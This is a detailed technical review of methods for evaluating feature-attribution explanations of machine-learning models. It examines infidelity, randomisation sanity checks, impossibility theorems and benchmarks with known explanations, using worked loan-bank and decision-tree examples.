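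Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of Inception V3 in 17 steps, from the output to the input. The gradient changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, even when no trained weights remained. They concluded that the latter method was unsuitable for tasks such as debugging a model. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation's heatmaps still highlighted most of the digit in MNIST images.

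When they kept the signs of the Integrated Gradients scores, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. It stayed high when they ignored the signs, because Integrated Gradients multiplies an average gradient by the pixel values, which are the same for both networks. Suppose three pixels have the values 10, 3 and 1, and the gradient at each is either 1 or −1. Randomising the gradient can change the order of the three contributions, but their absolute values are always 10, 3 and 1.

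Yeh and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test, which they supplied in response to their reviewers, according to the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019). They randomised only the final layer of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. This layer turns the network's features into a score for each class. The table gives the average rank correlation between the explanations of the original network and those of the randomised one.

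| Explanation | Correlation with signs | Correlation without signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Square | 0.13 | 0.28 |

With signs, all five explanations passed. Without signs, Square had by far the lowest correlation. Yeh and colleagues took this as support for the hypothesis that explanations with low infidelity are also faithful.

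The signed results don't favour Square. The smoothed gradient had a lower correlation, 0.10 against 0.13, although its infidelity on ImageNet was six times as high. Differences this small probably mean little. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that for Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation fell close to zero when only the last layer was randomised and stayed there as the rest of the network was randomised. Rank correlation can't separate methods that all fall close to zero at the first step.

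A least-infidelity explanation also passes the test almost automatically. In the formula for the minimiser, the matrix M depends only on the perturbations, and the model affects the scores through the changes in its output. A new final layer gives new output changes and therefore new scores. If the bank in the loan example replaced its coefficients (2, −3, 1) with the random numbers (−1, 4, 0.5), the least-infidelity explanation would become (−1, 4, 0.5). The test therefore confirms that the minimiser is not an edge detector, which already follows from the formula.

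Useless explanations can pass the test for the same reason. Suppose a program seeds a random number generator with the model's output and assigns the resulting numbers to the pixels. Any change in the output would produce a completely different heatmap, with a correlation of about zero with the original. The program would beat every method in the table, even though the numbers it assigns would contain no information about any pixel.

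Square's low correlation without signs has at least one explanation unrelated to faithfulness. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues multiplied the gradients by the image, so bright areas stand out in the heatmaps of both networks. Square estimates each pixel's contribution directly from the regression, without this multiplication. Yeh and colleagues also noticed that, for the randomised network, the gradient heatmaps still focused on bright objects, while Square tended to pick out random ones.

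### Later criticism of the randomisation test

A low correlation may also be due to noise. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, analysed the structural similarity index, which Adebayo and colleagues had used alongside rank correlation to compare heatmaps. They proved that when two heatmaps have no negative correlation, the expected size of the index is smallest if they are uncorrelated, so random noise gets an almost perfect result on the randomisation test. Rank correlation has the same weakness, because it averages zero for two independent sets of random numbers.

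Square's heatmaps may well have been noisy. Yeh and colleagues measured stability by scaling each heatmap to length 1 and recording the furthest it moved across 50 slightly altered copies of the image. Two heatmaps of length 1 with nothing in common are about 1.41 apart. On ImageNet, Square moved by 1.33 on average, more than any other explanation, while the smoothed gradient moved by 0.59. A tiny change to the image could therefore produce a Square heatmap almost unrelated to the original, even though the trained network was the same. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the regression must estimate about 12,500 scores from 20,000 samples, which could account for much of this instability. A simple control would be to explain the same image and network twice, using separate samples. If the correlation between those two heatmaps, ignoring signs, were only 0.3, then a correlation of 0.28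 after randomisation would be no evidence of sensitivity to the weights.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful explanation should still somewhat resemble the original when only the top layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, the layers above them can't either, whether trained or random. In one of their photographs, the surface of a lake correctly had low scores before and after randomisation. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron with random weights, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any in the other. By their theorem, the less active group has at most about a 3% chance of making the larger positive contribution.

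Some architectures, such as ResNets, preserve even more because their skip connections carry signals around a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer inside a ResNet-34, the network's class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful explanation had to stay similar too. Yeh and colleagues randomised only the final layer of a ResNet-50, which no skip connection bypasses, so the argument about intact lower layers applies to their result but this objection doesn't.

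The randomisation test's rankings also differ from those of measures closer to infidelity. Binder and colleagues took 1,000 ImageNet images, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each with blurred copies and recorded how far the prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the gradient and Integrated Gradients, although it did worse than both under randomisation. The same reversal appears in the 2019 infidelity scores, where Guided Backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet was 0.15, lower than every other method's except Square's. Yet Yeh and colleagues left it out of their randomisation table, where it would have been the most useful test of whether methods with low infidelity are also sensitive to the weights.

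It is uncertain whether Guided Backpropagation really fails. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit, so the heatmaps of a trained network and a random one may both reasonably highlight the digit. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps would differ. In one, they paired photographs from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. The plain gradient did the same. Yona and Greenfeld compared example heatmaps by eye, which is weaker evidence than a correlation over many images, but the examples show that the method can respond to training. They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate existing methods.

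Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair it. One of their two versions averages each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing heatmaps. As the noise objection predicts, gradient methods lost the most from this change. The other version randomises the whole network and avoids comparing heatmaps directly. It calculates

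(ξ(ê) − ξ(e)) / ξ(e)

where e is the original explanation, ê is the explanation of the randomised network, and ξ is the entropy of a histogram of the scores, a measure of how evenly they spread across the range. The idea is that a random network gives less certain outputs, so a faithful explanation of it should be more disordered.

Under this version, Guided Backpropagation overtook the gradient and SmoothGrad, but purely random scores, included as a lower limit, didn't always come last. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of all three versions from 0 to 1 by checking whether the results stayed the same after minor disturbances and changed after severe ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the repaired versions between 0.53 and 0.74, a modest improvement. All ten attribution methods changed to some degree when the weights did, so all ten passed the yes-or-no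 form of the test.

The test is still accepted in that form. Binder and colleagues agree that an explanation should change when changing the weights alters the model's behaviour, and they object only to ranking the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey recommend the same use in their 2026 checklist. They ask researchers to report a randomisation test and, as a separate item, a measure of faithfulness such as infidelity, and they say that a method largely insensitive to the weights shouldn't by itself support strong claims about a model's reasoning. Papers differ on whether to treat the test as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the criticisms and uses the test only as a "complementary diagnostic tool", while *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) calls it a fidelity test and measures how much the heatmaps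 change. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, also lists it under fidelity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more statistical version. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. Yeh and colleagues compared each explanation with that of a single randomised network, but this paper recommends analysing many and checking whether the trained network's result stands out. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The paper calls passing such a test "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations may fit a trained network equally well, and the test can't show which is right. It also wouldn't distinguish between the two banks' loan programs, which have the same least-infidelity explanation, because randomising the coefficients of either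 would change that explanation.

### Guessing which half the model used

The experiment with people had an advantage over the other two because Yeh and colleagues knew roughly what the right answer was. They made images with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption naming an animal in the other, and trained two models to tell the classes apart. For the first model, the photograph and caption always agreed. It learned to use the photograph, with 90% accuracy from the photograph alone and 50%, no better than chance, from the caption alone. For the second model, they replaced 60% of the photographs with ones from another class. It learned to use the caption, with 98% accuracy from the caption alone and 50% from the photograph alone.

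Sixteen people then looked at images whose photograph and caption matched, along with the model's prediction and a heatmap, and guessed which half of the image the model relied on. Each person did this for both models and four explanations. One explanation, OPT, minimised infidelity for perturbations that removed the left or right half of the image.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
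|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| OPT | 0.00 | 0.88 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with the human results. The order is the same in both columns, but nearly all the evidence comes from OPT. Sixteen people and two models give 32 guesses per explanation, so the accuracies for the other three explanations correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers. Random guessing would average 16, so there is no sign that reducing infidelity from 0.55 to 0.35 helped anyone. With OPT, participants gave 28 correct answers, and random guessing would do at least that well only about once in 100,000 attempts.

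These guesses are better evidence than people's preferences between heatmaps, because Yeh and colleagues checked them against a known answer. Still, a wrong guess might mean the heatmap was hard to read, not that its scores were wrong. Adding up the scores in each half by computer would have distinguished the two.

The larger problem is that OPT's perturbations matched the question. Participants had to say whether the caption or the photograph mattered more, and OPT in effect removes each in turn and displays the results. Suppose that removing the caption lowers the model's output by 4 and removing the photograph lowers it by 0.2. OPT then only has to make the contributions in the caption's half add up to 4 and those in the photograph's half add up to 0.2. With thousands of pixels to adjust, this is always possible, so OPT can reach zero infidelity for any model, however non-linear. The perturbations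 don't constrain how the scores are distributed within each half.

So the experiment supports a narrow version of the claim. If someone wants to know which of two known regions a model depends on, and the perturbations remove exactly those regions, the least-infidelity explanation can show them. Yeh and colleagues didn't show participants Square, the explanation from the randomisation test. It would have been a harder case, because its perturbations don't reveal the boundary between photograph and caption.

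Even the narrow version depends on each model using only one half. A third model could read both the photograph and the caption but give the same output if only one of them is missing. OPT would give each half a total of zero and still have zero infidelity, although the model uses both.

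## Theorems and small counterexamples

A model that reads a photograph and a caption, either of which is enough on its own, computes a logical OR. Because there are only two features, a reader can check every removal by hand and find the step where the argument for minimising infidelity fails. General theorems show that similar failures affect whole families of attribution methods.

### AND and OR

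Suppose two banks each award one point for paperwork. The AND bank awards it only to applicants who supply both a payslip and a tax return. The OR bank accepts either document. An applicant who supplies both documents has the input (1, 1) and gets the point from each bank. The baseline is zero, which represents a missing document.

| Documents removed | Fall in score, AND bank | Fall in score, OR bank | Fall predicted from (½, ½) |
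|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Tax return | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If μ removes one document at a time, minimising infidelity gives (1, 1) for the AND bank and (0, 0) for the OR bank, both with zero infidelity. The attribution (0, 0) is correct for single removals, but it suggests that the OR bank ignores the documents, and an applicant who believed this and sent neither would lose the point. The argument requires perturbations that would expose a wrong attribution, and these don't because μ never removes both documents.

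Under Shapley weighting, both banks get (½, ½). The predicted drop from removing one document is wrong by ½ in each case, too low for the AND bank and too high for the OR bank, so the squared error is always ¼. Neither the explanation nor its infidelity shows which bank is which, although the OR bank would accept an applicant with a missing payslip and the AND bank wouldn't. The failure this time comes from assuming that the model is nearly linear over the perturbations, not from the choice of perturbations, since the single removals do distinguish the banks. Integrated Gradients has the same problem. Sarpong and Commey calculate that it gives (½, ½) for AND, and the same calculation gives (½, ½) for OR.

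AND is the product ab, and OR is a + b − ab. An attribution can fit the terms a and b exactly, so all the error comes from the product, which differs between the two banks only in its sign. For any μ that removes these documents, the two banks therefore have the same residual infidelity, and their least-infidelity explanations add up to (1, 1). Shapley weighting splits that total equally between the banks, but making the three removals equally likely gives scores of (⅔, ⅔) for AND and (⅓, ⅓) for OR, with a residual of 1/9 for both.

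### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much broader result about methods that are both complete and linear. Its version of completeness uses the average output over the baseline, which can be a single input or a distribution, such as the training data. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Together, the two properties imply that feature j in such a model gets a score of f_j(x_j) minus the average of f_j over the baseline. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

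The theorem is about what someone can infer from an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who wants to know a model's counterfactual behaviour, meaning how the output would change if a feature moved within some distance of its current value. A loan applicant might ask whether a slightly higher income would raise the score or lower it. The user sees only the attribution and picks one answer, perhaps with the help of a coin. Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is correct. Both are worst-case figures, calculated for the model on which the user does worst. The theorem states that, for any rule the user might follow,

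specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attribution gives a sensitivity and specificity of 0.5 each, which already reaches the limit of 1 on their sum. Under this limit, a rule with a sensitivity of 0.9 has a specificity of at most 0.1.

The theorem assumes first that the baseline sometimes falls outside the range the user is asking about. This is usually true, since a black pixel or an income of zero is far from most inputs. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones that behave in either of the two ways near the input and follow straight lines elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks meet this condition when the two behaviours are themselves piecewise linear, but the condition fails if, for example, a bank is known to use only linear models.

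### Bending the model away from the input

The proof builds two models that behave differently near the input but get the same score. Consider three models that depend only on income, in tens of thousands of dollars. The applicant earns 4, the baseline is 0, and the question is about incomes between 3 and 5.

| Model | Below 3 | From 3 upwards | Output at 0 | Output at 4 | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
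| A | x | x | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 5x/3 | 8 − x | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 6 − x | x | 6 | 4 | −2 |

A higher income would help this applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, but any complete method gives income a score of 4 in both. If a user who sees a 4 answers "raise" with probability p, the specificity is at most p and the sensitivity at most 1 − p. Model C shows the reverse problem, since it is identical to A for incomes between 3 and 5 but its output at the baseline gives income a negative score. Choosing the slope for incomes below 3 can give income any score without changing the model near the applicant. Linearity extends the construction to models with many features, because each feature's score depends only on its own function.

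All three scores have zero infidelity when μ sets income to zero. They correctly predict what would happen to an applicant with no income, but the applicant asked about a small raise. If model A's upper section were extended to a line that reaches 4 at zero income, the score would be 0, although the output would still rise with income near the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues give a real example of inferring no effect from a score near zero. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to show that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's survival results.

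### Average cases and experiments

The theorem concerns the worst case, so real models might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also study the one-feature models axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They state that if the average of xⁿ at the baseline is between ½ and 1, the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of these models.

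The proof also needs the average of x at the baseline to be zero, a condition missing from the statement. For n = 2 and a baseline that is equally likely to be −0.8 or 0.8, both conditions hold, and the signs differ for about 31% of models. With 0.8 as the only baseline, the stated condition still holds, but the signs differ for only about 2%. So how often the signs differ depends heavily on the baseline, even for models this simple.

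Their experiments used five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, protein location and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset and explained 20 test examples for each. The two tasks were to determine whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. To find the right answers, they ran the model at 20 values of the feature, within 10% of its spread on either side of the original value.

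SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On the tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On the images, every method was close to random. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on tabular data were simpler, so local slopes were a better guide to their behaviour.

Part of the failure on the first task may come from the test's assumption that a higher score is evidence that raising the feature would help. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give contributions, not slopes, so a helpful feature with a below-average value can get a negative score even in a linear model. Dividing each score by the feature's distance from the baseline would correct this. Using each feature's minimum as the baseline also removes the problem, because no value can be below it. Integrated Gradients did generally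 better with that baseline than with the average. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers any way of interpreting the scores.

The results aren't evidence against minimising infidelity in general. SmoothGrad also minimises an infidelity, for small random noise, and in these experiments LIME fitted a linear model to noisy copies of the input. The minimisers that did better used perturbations that resembled the changes in the task.

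### Which explanations the theorem covers

The theorem limits what a user can learn from attribution methods that meet its two requirements, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do. Sarpong and Commey inaccurately summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. The theorem covers the usual version of SHAP, which fills in missing features without regard to the ones that remain. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional SHAP, which takes the remaining features into account, but don't prove one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends a separate result, about rankings of correlated features, to conditional SHAP.

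SHAP, Integrated Gradients and occlusion each minimise a particular infidelity. The theorem as stated doesn't cover occlusion, because occlusion isn't complete, but the proof still works for it. The proof uses models that are sums of one-feature functions. On such a model, the effect of removing several features by setting them to a single baseline is exactly the sum of the effects of removing each one. Any μ made of such removals therefore gives the same scores, provided that it determines them uniquely. So when μ consists only of removals to a distant baseline, the least-infidelity explanation can't show how the model responds to small changes.

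Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient, by contrast, can be used to answer questions about sensitivity perfectly for small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. The function sin²(kx) has a slope of zero at x = 0, but it rises to 1 at x = π/(2k), which is arbitrarily close to zero for large k. So for any distance the user chooses, there is a differentiable model whose gradient is misleading within that distance.

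Potyka and colleagues nevertheless argue that the gradient should be the preferred method for differentiable models with continuous inputs. They prove that any attribution whose signs are correct near the input must agree with the gradient's signs. They also illustrate its limits with a classifier whose probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x²)). At x = −0.5 the probability is 0.56. Raising x to 0 lowers it to 0.5, but raising x to 1 increases it to 0.73, so no single sign is correct for both changes.

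*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) defines an explanation as informative if learning it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced a known output. Complexity here is how well the functions in the set can fit random noise. By this definition, the gradient is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The gradient becomes informative when the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are limited, and SHAP does when the user knows that the tree is shallow. Günther and colleagues therefore conjecture that a model with useful explanations for every input must be simple.

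### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem of Han and colleagues applies to any explanation that approximates the model f with a simpler function from a class G. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any function in G can achieve. If an explanation fits f well in one neighbourhood of the input, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G).

The explanation belongs to G, so by definition its largest error over all inputs is at least d(f, G). Any neighbourhood that contains the input with that error is enough for the proof. For the AND bank, the attribution with the smallest worst-case error is (⅔, ⅔), which is wrong by ⅓ on every removal, so d is 1/9 in squared error. The attribution (1, 1) is perfect on single removals but wrong by 1 when both documents are missing. Han and colleagues state the theorem for the largest error, while infidelity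 is an average, but the two are equal if μ always draws the worst perturbation.

This objection is weaker than it may appear. The bad neighbourhood could contain only inputs nobody cares about, such as applicants with negative incomes. If the model belongs to G, d is zero and one explanation can fit everywhere. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that their result is stronger because it places the failure in the region around the input the user asked about.

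### How large the error from interactions can be

In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) study how badly additive scores can fit simple functions whose features act jointly. One such function is the AND of d features, where removing any feature lowers the output from 1 to 0. They prove lower bounds on the absolute error summed over all 2^d subsets. From numerical solutions for 2 to 20 features, they conjecture that the minimum total error grows exponentially, and they find a similar pattern for squared errors.

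You et al. contrast this with Bilodeau et al.'s theorem, describing it as a result about highly non-linear models. But the theorem only requires the class of possible models to be rich, and its counterexamples can be as simple as model B, which has two straight sections and no interactions. Interactions between features and bends in the model's response to a single feature are separate reasons for an attribution to fail.

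A growing total doesn't imply high infidelity, because infidelity is an average. For squared errors, the exact answer is easy to derive. Suppose μ decides whether to remove each feature by tossing a coin. By symmetry, every feature gets the same score t. The number of features removed, K, has a mean of d/2, and K² has a mean of d(d + 1)/4. The best t is the ratio of these, 2/(d + 1), and the residual infidelity is

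1/(d + 1) − 1/2^d

Multiplying the average by the number of subsets gives a total of 2^d/(d + 1) − 1, which nearly doubles with each added feature when d is large, while the average falls towards zero. If the AND bank asks for 20 documents, each document gets a score of about 0.095, and the residual infidelity is only 0.048, compared with almost 1 for an explanation that scores every document zero. Yet the explanation implies that losing one document would lower the output by about a tenth of a point, when it would actually lower it by a whole point.

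Infidelity is low here because a typical perturbation removes about ten documents, for which the predicted fall is 0.95. Fewer than one perturbation in 50,000 removes exactly one document, so errors on single removals hardly affect the average. But an applicant is much more likely to forget one document than ten.

### Choosing perturbations to match the question

Bilodeau et al. and Han et al. both recommend deciding what an explanation is for before choosing a method. An applicant who wants to know the effect of leaving out one document needs a μ that removes one document at a time, which makes the explanation exactly right for both banks. For the question about a slightly higher income, μ should vary income between 3 and 5. The slope that minimises infidelity is then 1 for models A and C and −1 for model B, and infidelity is again zero.

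What an attribution measures also depends on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores for the AND function from (½, ½) to (0, 1). The new baseline represents an applicant who supplied only the payslip, so the tax return gets all the credit.

With a suitable μ, low infidelity guarantees a limited kind of faithfulness. By Markov's inequality, if the infidelity is v, the error exceeds t for at most a fraction v/t² of the perturbations drawn from μ. For example, an infidelity of 0.01 means that the prediction is off by more than 0.5 for at most 4% of perturbations. This holds for any model, linear or not. But the guarantee requires low infidelity, and even the lowest achievable value may be high. It also doesn't cover perturbations that μ rarely or never produces.

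Matching works best when a user has one question and can request an explanation for it. A bank that sends everyone the same kind of explanation can't know whether an applicant will ask about a forgotten document or a pay rise.

### Reporting the residual

Publishing the residual infidelity alongside the scores would help expose some failures. Suppose the model's output is |x − 4|, where x is the applicant's income, and μ shifts income from its current value of 4 by an amount drawn uniformly from [−1, 1]. The slope that minimises infidelity is zero, which might suggest that the model ignores income. But the residual is ⅓, the same as the infidelity of an explanation that predicts no change, so a reader can tell that the score captures none of the change in the model's output.

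But AND and OR have the same residual, so it can't distinguish them. The residual is zero for the OR bank when μ removes documents one at a time. It is also zero for models A, B and C when μ sets income to zero, so it wouldn't reveal the failure in the impossibility theorem's counterexamples.

Günther and colleagues suggest a stronger form of disclosure, in which the developer vouches for the explanation across a region around the input. They prove that this can make explanations informative without restricting the class of models. A developer could more easily supply the infidelity averaged over the same region, but a low average would still allow large errors at a few points.

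### Querying the model directly

Someone who can run the model doesn't need to infer its behaviour from an attribution. Two extra runs, each with one document missing, show whether a bank requires both documents (AND) or accepts either one (OR). Raising the applicant's income slightly and running the model again shows whether a raise would help.

Questions about several features can require many more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output changes by no more than the largest change in any feature, and a user who wants to know whether raising ten features by up to 0.05 each could raise the output by at least 0.01. They estimate that about 20,000 random runs would detect such an effect over 90% of the time, with no false alarms.

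That estimate is too low in the worst case because it assumes that the region where the output rises lies entirely inside the range being searched. If the output is highest when all ten features are at their maximum, the part of that region inside the range can be only half as wide along each feature, which makes it about a thousand times smaller. Finding it 90% of the time would then take about 22 million random runs. A regular grid with three evenly spaced values per feature needs only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs, and at least one of them is always close enough to the peak to reveal the effect. Three runs are enough for a single feature, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features. The guarantee also depends on knowing how fast the output can change.

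Direct querying answers the user's question, but it doesn't support the argument for minimising infidelity, because the answer doesn't use the attribution. Most people who receive explanations, such as a loan applicant who gets a letter from the bank, also can't query the model.

### Adding interaction terms

Scoring groups of features as well as single features removes the error in the AND and OR examples. A group's score is lost if any member of the group is missing. AND needs only a score of 1 for the pair of documents. OR needs 1 for each document and −1 for the pair, so removing one document loses 1 and −1, which sum to zero. Both explanations have zero infidelity for every removal, and they differ from each other. You et al. prove that group scores can achieve zero infidelity for any polynomial, with at most one group for each set of features that the polynomial multiplies together.

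The number of groups can be very large. AND with 20 documents still needs only one, but OR with 20 documents needs a score for every non-empty subset, which makes 1,048,575 scores. To keep the number manageable, You and colleagues train a network that selects at most 20 groups of image patches or words, runs an existing model on each group separately and adds up the weighted results. The groups and their contributions describe this combined model exactly, but they don't explain the original model's prediction from the whole input or show how that model processes each group.

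In *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), the user specifies a change from one input to another, and the method divides the resulting change in output into the effects of single features and of their interactions. This would distinguish the AND bank from the OR bank. Interaction terms alone wouldn't distinguish models A and B, which have only one feature, so the user would still have to ask about a small change in income instead of its removal.

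## Tests on models whose workings are known

The AND and OR banks are easy to judge because anyone can read their rules. Researchers have also built larger models whose correct explanations are known in advance, and they run two kinds of experiment on them. The first tests infidelity as a measure, by computing it for the correct explanation and checking that the result is low. The second tests the attributions that minimise infidelity, by checking whether they pick out the features the model really uses. The two experiments can disagree. For instance, the correct explanation might have high infidelity while the attributions that minimise infidelity still highlight the right features.

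### Decision trees and their paths

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on a single feature, so its path from the first test to the last shows which features it used. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used such paths to check infidelity and three other measures. They trained one tree on each of two sets of 52,000 synthetic images, keeping 2,000 images from each set for the test. Every image measures 128 by 128 pixels and contains circles, squares and crosses. The backgrounds are black in the first set and textured in the second. The tree has to predict the number

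y = ½ sin(πc/2) + ¼ sin(πs/2) + ⅙ sin(πr/2)

where c, s and r are the numbers of circles, squares and crosses.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explained each prediction by giving a score to every pixel on the tree's path and zero to all other pixels. They based each score on impurity, which measures how mixed the training labels are at that point in the tree. They regarded these explanations as perfect, so they expected an infidelity of 0 and a value of 1 on the other measures.

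| Measure | Expected | Average, black backgrounds | Average, textured backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | 86.3 million |
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate both correlate the attribution scores of the removed pixels with the change in the output. Region Perturbation removes regions from most to least important and tracks the output. Its highest possible value depends on how far the output can fall for a given image, so 1 may not be a suitable target.

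Infidelity also varied enormously between images. On black backgrounds it ranged from 0 to 481, with a standard deviation of 23.6. On textured backgrounds the lowest value was 3.09 and the highest was 47.8 billion, and that one image accounts for more than a quarter of the average. The paper gives a standard deviation of 11 billion for the textured set, but with that average and maximum it can't exceed about 2 billion. The true figure may be 1.1 billion.

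Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They attribute the worse results on textured backgrounds to perturbed images that look unlike the training data. *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) notes that such measures have drawn criticism for unreliable results, and lists them separately from benchmarks with known explanations.

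### The scale of the scores

The simpler explanation for the infidelity results is that the scores were in the wrong units. If a model computes f = 10a and a is 1, removing a lowers the output by 10. An attribution of 1 identifies the only feature, but it predicts a fall of 1, so its infidelity is (10 − 1)² = 81.

The results of the decision-tree study suggest the same problem on a much larger scale. The labels all lie between −11/12 and 11/12, and a regression tree outputs averages of its training labels, so no perturbation can change its output by more than 11/6, or about 1.83. An explanation that scored every pixel zero would therefore have an infidelity of at most 3.4 on any image in either set. An infidelity of 47.8 billion means that the predicted changes were typically wrong by about 219,000. Almost all of that error must come from the size of the scores, because the tree's output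 changes so little by comparison.

Captum's optional correction would have removed most of it. It multiplies the predictions by

β = E[Iᵀφ · (f(x) − f(x − I))] / E[(Iᵀφ)²]

which is 10 in the example, so the infidelity falls from 81 to 0. With this correction, both averages in the decision-tree study would have been below 3.4, the limit for all-zero scores.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used Quantus, which rescales the scores only if the user asks it to. Its built-in option divides them by their maximum, regardless of the model's output. In the example, this would turn the correct score of 10 into 1 and raise its infidelity from 0 to 81. The paper doesn't give the settings, but the results suggest that this option was off. If it had been on, no score could have exceeded 1. With the default patches of four by four pixels, blacking out a pure white patch (255 in all three colour channels) would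 then have given a predicted fall of at most 12,240, so the infidelity could have been no higher than about 150 million.

The pixel scale also matters, because Quantus multiplies each score by the change in the pixel. For a pixel with brightness 200, a score of 0.5 gives a predicted fall of 100. With the same image scaled from 0 to 1, the predicted fall is 0.39, although a tree trained on that scale would make the same decisions. As with MNIST, the scores of black background pixels don't count.

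However, rescaling can hide a wrong sign, because Captum's β can be negative. For f = 10a, an attribution of −1 has the wrong sign but gets a β of −10 and an infidelity of 0. Requiring β to be positive or zero would prevent this.

### Path scores as predictions

Even with the right units, a decision path needn't predict how the output will change. For example, a tree might use two pixels, a and b, each either bright (1) or black (0). It tests a first. If a is bright, the output is 1 when b is bright and 2 when b is black. If a is black, the output is 1 when b is bright and 0 when b is black. If the four possible images are equally common in the training data, the variance of the labels, the usual measure of impurity for numerical outputs, is 0.5 at the first test and 0.25 at the second. For an image with both pixels bright, the path explanation is therefore (0.5, 0.25).

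| Pixels blacked out | Actual fall in output | Fall predicted from (0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.5 |
| b | −1 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

The explanation correctly shows that the tree tests both pixels. But it gives the higher score to a, which has no effect when removed alone, and it gives b a positive score although removing b raises the output. If the three removals are equally likely, its infidelity is 0.63, only slightly lower than the 0.67 for scoring both pixels zero. Rescaling lowers it only to 0.57, so scale is not the main problem. The lowest possible infidelity is 0.44, from scores of ⅔ for a and −⅓ for b, so no attribution of this tree could have reached the 0 that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues expected.

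These errors are expected, because impurity is a property of the training labels and is never negative. This may also explain part of the shortfall in the two correlation measures. The wrong units can't have contributed to that shortfall, because neither measure depends on the overall scale of the scores.

The study shows that an accurate record of the features a tree tested can have very high infidelity. But it can't show that infidelity fails on scores that were meant to predict output changes, because it didn't include any. It also didn't score a deliberately wrong explanation, such as the same weights on randomly chosen pixels. If the random pixels had lower infidelity after rescaling, the case against infidelity would be much stronger.

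### Comparing good explanations with bad ones

Other researchers test measures by comparing explanations, so they don't have to decide what score a perfect explanation should get. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses diagnosticity, which is how often a measure gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations. Suppose a language model answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it has learned that she is a singer. A good measure should give a better score to an explanation that mentions her singing than to one that mentions how many albums she has sold. *F-Fidelity* (2024) compares several explanation methods whose correct order is known beforehand, using images, time series and text. It reports that its measure recovers that order better than existing ones.

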